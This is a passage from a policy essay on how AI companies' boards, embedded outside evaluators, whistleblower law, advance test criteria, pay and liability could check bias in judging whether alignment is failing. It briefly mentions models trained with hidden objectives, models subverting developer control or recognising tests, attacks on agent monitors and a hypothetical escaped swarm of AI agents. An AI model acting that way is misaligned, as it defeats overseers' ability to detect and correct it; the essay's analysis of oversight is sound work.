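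Anthropic's safety policy also requires both the board and the Trust to approve any risk report that justifies going ahead partly by comparing Anthropic's risk with that of other developers. The rule covers the argument that a rival already has an equally dangerous model. The trustees don't have to sell the model, so they are better placed than its makers to reject that argument.

The rule could also give managers who want to avoid asking the Trust a reason to say that their model's risk is low in itself, without mentioning competitors. Suppose they think a model has a 3% chance of causing serious harm, and that 2.5 points of that risk would exist anyway because of a rival's model. Under the rule, they would need the Trust's approval to make that comparison openly, but not to lower the 3% estimate until the risk looked acceptable. Requiring approval for every major risk report would remove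 that temptation, though it would give the trustees far more technical work. Anthropic could also weaken the present rule, as it has weakened other parts of the same policy.

The trustees would need to understand alignment to do this well, and none of the four serving when Anthropic filed its prospectus had made a career in it. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, an economist, led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on the science of national security. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

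Their experience could still be useful. In March 2007 Bernanke told Congress that the trouble in risky home loans seemed likely to be contained, so he knows how wrong a well-informed official can be. Stubbs is used to judging technical claims outside his speciality. Feynman had never designed a rocket booster, but he saw why NASA's safety factor made no sense. He did, however, have access to the engineers and their records through the inquiry.

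The alignment expert on Anthropic's board is its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has worked on AI safety for a decade and co-wrote one of the field's best-known early papers. The three directors whom the Trust had chosen by late October were a co-founder of Netflix, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and the head of the drug company Novartis. When the other directors want an expert opinion on alignment, the board member they can turn to is Amodei, whose judgement they are supposed to check.

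OpenAI does better on expertise. Kolter has studied how to defeat the safeguards on language models, and the Foundation's board includes Paul Christiano, though he is only one director. Christiano was also one of Anthropic's original trustees, but he left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Trust had an empty seat that its members could fill with another alignment researcher.

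## Which outside checks, staff protections and pay rules would reduce the bias?

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's directors rely on the companies for most of what they know. Outside inspectors could tell them more, but inspectors may go easy on a company that can replace them. The best evidence on how to prevent such leniency comes from factories in western India.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires yearly environmental audits of factories that are likely to pollute heavily. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can disqualify auditors who cheat, and nobody may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors and factory managers said that a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

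Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 factories and changed four things for a randomly chosen half:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
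3. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat about a fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two systems, so it didn't depend on finding more honest people.

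The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut it most. The factories presumably expected the regulator to see accurate reports and act on them. The regulator can close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and it punishes the worst polluters hardest.

The researchers made all four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one mattered. The repeat readings must have been a strong deterrent, since an auditor who faked ten readings had only about an 11% chance of escaping every check. The experiment shows that better incentives can make people report what they know, but because many of these auditors probably knew their figures were false, we can learn less from it about people who have honestly misjudged the evidence.

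An overseer could test evaluators by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether they find it. This would help because a second agency can't check an alignment finding by repeating a measurement, as it could with smoke from a chimney. Anthropic researchers tried something like this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's inner workings or its training data, failed. Such tests could show which evaluators are competent and how much access they need, but only for faults that somebody already knows how to plant.

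### When having to explain yourself helps

Embedded evaluators might also improve the company's judgement, because staff would have to explain their reasoning to the evaluators. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research on accountability in 1999 and found that it makes people more self-critical only under narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to know that they will be questioned, because those who have already made up their minds mostly find better ways to justify their view. They must also not know what the questioner thinks, because they tend to drift towards that opinion if they do. The questioner should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and sound reasoning more than about a particular result.

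In a 1983 study by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case, and what they read first had too much influence on their verdict. This bias disappeared among those who knew from the start that they would have to justify the verdict, but telling people after they had read the evidence made no difference.

Outsiders have usually questioned AI companies too late. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, but the non-profit METR didn't publish its review of one section until May, after Anthropic had taken a public position. Probably the best argument for embedding evaluators inside a company is that they can ask questions while staff are still deciding what a test result means. But METR publishes its opinions about AI risk, so staff can guess what it expects to hear.

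### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers), Transluce (which studies how to oversee AI) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe Anthropic's terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

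| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses their models free | The same for METR, while Apollo is becoming a for-profit company and Goodfire already is one |
| Access | Office space, company computers and internal tools, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models, records and tools for an agreed task, with no access to the internal messaging system and limits on which staff they can talk to |
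| Duration | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, with a second Transluce study planned |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified | Confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and Transluce can't publish results about internal models |

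Anthropic's terms are clearly better for an evaluator who expects to find something unwelcome. OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees with the most worrying information may be the least willing to talk on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

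Both companies chose their own evaluators, so neither has adopted the first change from Gujarat. METR's funding is much more independent than that of Gujarat's old auditors. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees. In six months it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources, roughly what Anthropic earned every nine hours in the third quarter.

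But an evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study early in 2026, and METR let them withdraw silently at any point until they approved the use of their private information. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR admits that it designed the study this way partly because it relies on good relations with companies. It also says that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a good sign, but the companies could withdraw from an evaluation that was going badly, whereas Gujarat's factories could not withdraw from their audits.

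METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section, part of Anthropic's February risk report, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has continued to work with METR, so METR has not yet lost access over its criticism.

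Anthropic's other large arrangement looks more like the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. In announcing the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a second reason to want the technology to seem safe. The rating agencies likewise depended on fees from those they judged.

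A levy could replace such payments. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 0.1% levy on the company would raise about $17 million a quarter, enough to support a group about the size of METR. A public body could collect the levy from every frontier company and assign evaluators at random. Finding enough evaluators would be harder, because very few groups can do this work. Four evaluators who all hoped to work with the same companies again would be much less independent than Gujarat's auditors were, even if they were assigned at random.

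Both Amodei and his company compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The comparison should also worry them, because the finance professor David Beim, who studied after the 2008 financial crisis why supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had missed so much, found that they deferred to the banks. One supervisor told him that this had begun within three weeks. METR's staff have only an agreement, without the legal authority those supervisors had. Moving evaluators between companies might help, though they would need time to learn each company's systems.

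### Can the evaluators say that alignment is hard?

Amodei gave embedded evaluators the jobs of checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of its models and training methods. METR may publish its own view of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, so it could report that Anthropic's rules are inadequate even if Anthropic follows all of them.

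OpenAI has hired outside organisations to run limited checks on alignment itself. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests can't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough. Mowshowitz points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

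These jobs all concern models that already exist. The strong conclusion is about the systems a company plans to build next, and no evaluator at either company is specifically assigned to judge whether present methods will work on those. METR seems free to address the question at Anthropic. But to answer it well, its staff would need to know what the next model will look like, and Anthropic generally withholds the architecture because they may also work for rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will try to share such details when they really matter.

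Time also limits outside checks. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of even one incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and work out whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. Apollo has four months to check claims about training, testing, internal use and monitoring.

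Evaluators can make the largest difference when they look for failures. In two three-week exercises in 2026, outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses both times. Such evaluators succeed by finding problems, as did the group that tested the Space Shuttle's software. A company could ask evaluators to build the best case that its alignment methods will fail on its next model, and publish that case beside its own.

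Evaluators of AI companies can currently only inform the public and hope that a board, a government or a customer acts, however good their reports are. Audits in Gujarat had more force because a regulator could close the audited factory.

### Protecting staff who speak up

Evaluators learn much from employees, who may be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. The dismissals came while OpenAI was negotiating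 with its assessors. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main law that specifically protects AI staff. A frontier developer may not punish employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors at least once a quarter what comes through it.

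The law has three gaps. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon would probably not qualify. Its list of people an employee may report to doesn't include outside evaluators. And someone who believes that alignment methods will fail on a model two generations away may find it hard to meet the law's requirement that the danger be specific. California could easily add accredited evaluators to the list and extend the protection to all technical staff. The third gap is harder to close without protecting every disagreement about research.

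Federal law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against investors. The SEC also pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people whose information leads to large penalties, and this could make up for shares they lose by reporting. The protection and the payments would help an employee who could prove that leaders believed alignment was failing and told investors the opposite, but they would do little for one who only thought the leaders were wrong.

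The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even if the company had broken no law. As of December 2026, the bill still seems to be waiting for a vote, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

Legal protection makes it less risky for employees to speak up, but it can't help those who have talked themselves out of their worries. An employee who wins a case may still be unable to get another job in the industry.

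### Deciding beforehand what would count

A company could write down, before it sees the evidence, what would persuade it that alignment is hard. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways to stop people putting more money into a failing product. One method that worked was having people set a minimum result beforehand and agree to reconsider if the product missed it. Another was judging them by how well they made the decision instead of by how the product did.

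A criterion for alignment might read like this:

*Before we train a much more capable model, outside evaluators will test our best existing one in realistic situations that we have never seen. They will count only runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test, and continue until they have 3,000. If it secretly does serious harm in any of them, it fails. We may then change our methods and try once more, in new situations. If it fails again, we will treat this as evidence of a hard world, and will not train the larger model until an outside panel agrees that a new method works.*

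The test uses 3,000 runs because a model that does serious harm once in 1,000 runs has only about a 5% chance of getting through that many without doing so (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A model that does it once in 10,000 runs has about a 74% chance. The limit of two attempts matters because a company that could retest after every failure would eventually pass.

The test would be expensive. If the model suspected a test in 96% of runs, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did for UK AISI, the evaluators would need about 75,000 runs to collect 3,000 usable ones. They might also miss suspicions that the model never wrote down. The company would have to say in advance whether it would count as a failure if the evaluators couldn't build situations realistic enough to finish the test. Otherwise it could carry on, on the grounds that nobody had shown the model was dangerous.

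The company should also write down how much each result would change its mind. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the world is hard. It expects to fail both attempts 60% of the time in a hard world and 10% of the time otherwise. Failing would then raise its estimate to 60%, and passing would lower it to 10%:

0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

0.2 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.1

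A company that had published these figures could still dismiss a failure as a fluke, but it would have to explain why it had expected something different. The figures also help prevent overconfidence after a pass, which is weak evidence about a model far more capable than the one tested.

Investors would know about the criterion when they bought their shares. The price would already reflect some chance of a stop, so the news would be less of a shock.

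One weakness of advance criteria is that companies have loosened their thresholds as models approached them. Anthropic could reduce that temptation by letting its Trust veto any change, or by making changes take effect only after six months. OpenAI could give its safety committee the same veto. Outsiders would also have to decide whether the model had failed, since managers who expect to lose a great deal by declaring a failure will hesitate to do so. Companies would then have a reason to lobby or replace evaluators whose test could stop their next model, so the evaluators would need the kind of independence that random assignment gave Gujarat's auditors.

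### Paying the people who judge safety

Some employees decide how dangerous a model is or sign the report that allows its release. If one of them held the average Anthropic stake of $44 million, a decision that cut the share price by a fifth would cost them nearly $9 million.

The company could swap these employees' shares for a broad index fund of the same value before they make their first judgement. For twenty people with average stakes, this would cost $880 million, about five days of Anthropic's revenue, and the company would receive shares of equal value in return. Britain's bank regulator already applies a similar principle by requiring banks to pay risk and compliance staff for doing that job well, independently of the profits of the businesses they oversee.

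The safety judges should still be well paid. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied large US bank holding companies and found that those with stronger risk management before the financial crisis took less extreme risks and had fewer bad loans. Their measure included whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. More careful banks may have chosen to pay risk officers well, so the pay might not have caused the difference. But a company that gave its safety staff neutral pay and low status could easily ignore them.

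Neutral pay would remove only part of the bias, because people can favour their own side even when they are paid a fixed fee, as the agents in the buyers-and-sellers experiment did. A safety judge who held an index fund instead of company shares would still have friends on the product team. The chief executive, whose opinion matters most, would probably keep his company shares.

### Vesting through a pause

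Ordinary employees worry that in a long pause a company might dismiss people who had nothing to train, and that they would lose their unvested shares. The company could promise to continue vesting through any pause it called for safety reasons, even for people it dismissed. It could also offer a year of continued vesting to anyone who resigned over safety and explained why in writing to the board or the Trust. Coxon would then have received some of the shares he gave up.

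Continued vesting protects the number of shares, but not their price. Suppose an employee has 10,000 unvested shares, worth $830,000 at Anthropic's offer price, and a pause cuts the price by 60%. With continued vesting, the employee would still receive shares worth $332,000, but would lose $498,000.

Guaranteeing the earlier price in cash would be expensive for the company. Unvested options at Anthropic had paper gains of about $46 billion at the end of September, so covering a 60% fall would cost roughly $28 billion. In the harsh version of the earlier illustration, Anthropic had $94 billion left after a year without a new model. The guarantee would use nearly a third of that and shorten the pause it was meant to make easier. A full guarantee might also tempt staff to favour a pause whenever the share price was about to fall anyway. Continued vesting without a price guarantee seems better.

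People who resign for other reasons might claim to be worried about safety. A company could accept some false claims in order to hear the true ones, especially if each person had to describe a specific concern to someone who could investigate it.

### Making the company pay for harm

Liability increases what a company loses by ignoring bad news, whereas the tools described so far reduce what it loses by admitting it. In the earlier example, a company that bore 90 of the 990 units of harm had a 10% threshold for raising the alarm. If courts made it bear 490 units, the threshold would fall to 2%.

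The kind of liability a company faces strongly affects this bias. Under a negligence rule, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and a memo that warned of the danger makes it look careless. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant and can save money by finding the problem early. European Union countries are due to apply strict liability to defective software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, for injuries and damage to people's property. But a maker can avoid liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. AI companies produce much of that knowledge about their own models, so the exception partly restores their incentive not to look for defects.

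The United States relies mainly on older kinds of lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit like this can punish a company long before a catastrophe.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because no company could afford to pay for them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts make companies pay extra for incidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an escaped swarm of AI agents does $10 million of damage, and the court finds that it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The company would pay the $10 million plus $100 million for the risk it took. The proposal would be difficult to apply because expert witnesses could dispute the probability for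 years.

Governments could also require insurance. An insurer with no stake in the next model would have to put a price on its dangers, and could demand inspections before offering cover, as American insurers of steam boilers have done since the 1860s. However, insurers usually set prices from past losses, and if alignment is hard, there are no past losses from it to study. They also refuse to cover unlimited risks. The owners of US nuclear plants must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but together these cover only about $16 billion, and the law caps the owners' liability at that amount. A similar scheme for AI would make companies care more about accidents the size of a bad cyberattack, but would have little effect on how they judge the risk of losing control of AI altogether.

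### Which tool acts on which pressure?

These tools work best against the pressure from employees' shares. They do almost nothing about the pressure on people who joined a company to make AI safe, because no payment or law can spare them from accepting that their work had not done so. Evaluators who never shared that mission can reach the conclusion first, but that doesn't make it less painful for staff to agree. The table includes joint limits between companies because no other measure here acts directly on competition.

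| Pressure | Tools that act on it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Strict liability and compulsory insurance make it more expensive to carry on | The company still loses its sales in a long stop |
| Investors | Published criteria let them price in a possible stop | They can still sell, or refuse new money |
| Staff shares | Neutral pay for safety judges, continued vesting, and legal protection for people who speak | Founders and most staff still lose when the price falls |
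| Mission | None directly | Staff must still accept that their work may have done harm |
| Past investment | Criteria written in advance, and evaluators who ask questions before anyone has decided | The founders still have a strategy to defend |
| Competition | Joint limits, with embedded evaluators to check them | Rivals outside the agreement can carry on |
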